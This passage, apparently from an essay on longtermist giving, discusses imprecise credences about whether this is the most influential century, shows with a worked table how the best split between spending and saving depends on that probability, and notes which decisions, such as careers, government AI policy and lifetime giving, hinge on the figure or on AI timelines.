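where p is the probability of the hypothesis. At 0.1 per cent this comes to about 1.1, and at 15 per cent it comes to about 15.9. If saving the money is worth 1.05, every probability in the range favours spending. If saving is worth 20, every probability favours saving. In between, the range gives no verdict, and the donor needs either better evidence or some other reason to choose.

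An imprecise credence seems to describe what people know about the hypothesis more honestly than a single figure does. MacAskill's range of 0.1 to 1 per cent and his comment that it felt "very made-up" fit this view, though he didn't present the range as an imprecise credence.

One drawback of imprecise credences is that evidence may not narrow them. Suppose a person's priors run from 1 in 1 million to 5 per cent, and everyone agrees that the evidence has a Bayes factor of 100. After updating, the range runs from 0.01 to 84 per cent. Despite learning something very important, the person is left with a range that excludes almost nothing. Narrowing it would require a reason to reject some of the priors, and people have been unable to agree on one since 2019.

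### Decisions that depend on the figure

MacAskill suggested that credences of 0.1 per cent and 30 per cent would both justify significant spending now. That depends on how much is at stake if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a longtermist divides money between saving and work that is useful only if this is the most influential century. If it is, the work is worth K times as much as saving. Suppose also that both have logarithmic returns, as in Shulman's example. The best share to spend on the work is then

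pK/(pK + 1)

| Value of the work compared with saving, if the hypothesis is true (K) | p = 0.1 per cent | p = 1 per cent | p = 15 per cent | p = 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 60 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 100 times | 9 per cent | 50 per cent | 94 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 50 per cent | 91 per cent | 99 per cent | almost 100 per cent |

MacAskill's remark holds if K is at least 100 or so. Even with K at 100, raising the probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the bottom and top of his range, increases the share from 9 to 50 per cent. Raising it from 15 to 30 per cent, the difference between Karnofsky's two estimates, hardly changes the share. It is therefore much more useful to know whether the probability is 0.1 or 1 per cent than whether it is 15 or 30, but it is also harder to find out, because the answer depends more on the prior.

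People can divide their money more easily than their working lives. Someone choosing a career may have to commit mainly to reducing present risks or mainly to building up resources for the future, and a small change in the probability could change that decision. In practice, skills and job openings probably vary so much that they will usually matter more than such a change.

The figure makes almost no difference to governments. Even a government that cares only about its present citizens has a strong reason to reduce the risk from AI, whether or not some century in the distant future will be more influential. It needs to know how large the risk is and which policies would lower it.

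Donors who have decided to spend within their lifetimes don't need the figure either. They need to know when to spend, which depends largely on when powerful AI will arrive. This is the part of the problem on which forecasters can build up a track record. The next set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts gave 9 per cent. Others cover employment and the share of software in the American economy, so they will test forecasts of AI's effects as well as its abilities. A donor could hold back some money until then, but if Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the results may come too late to help.
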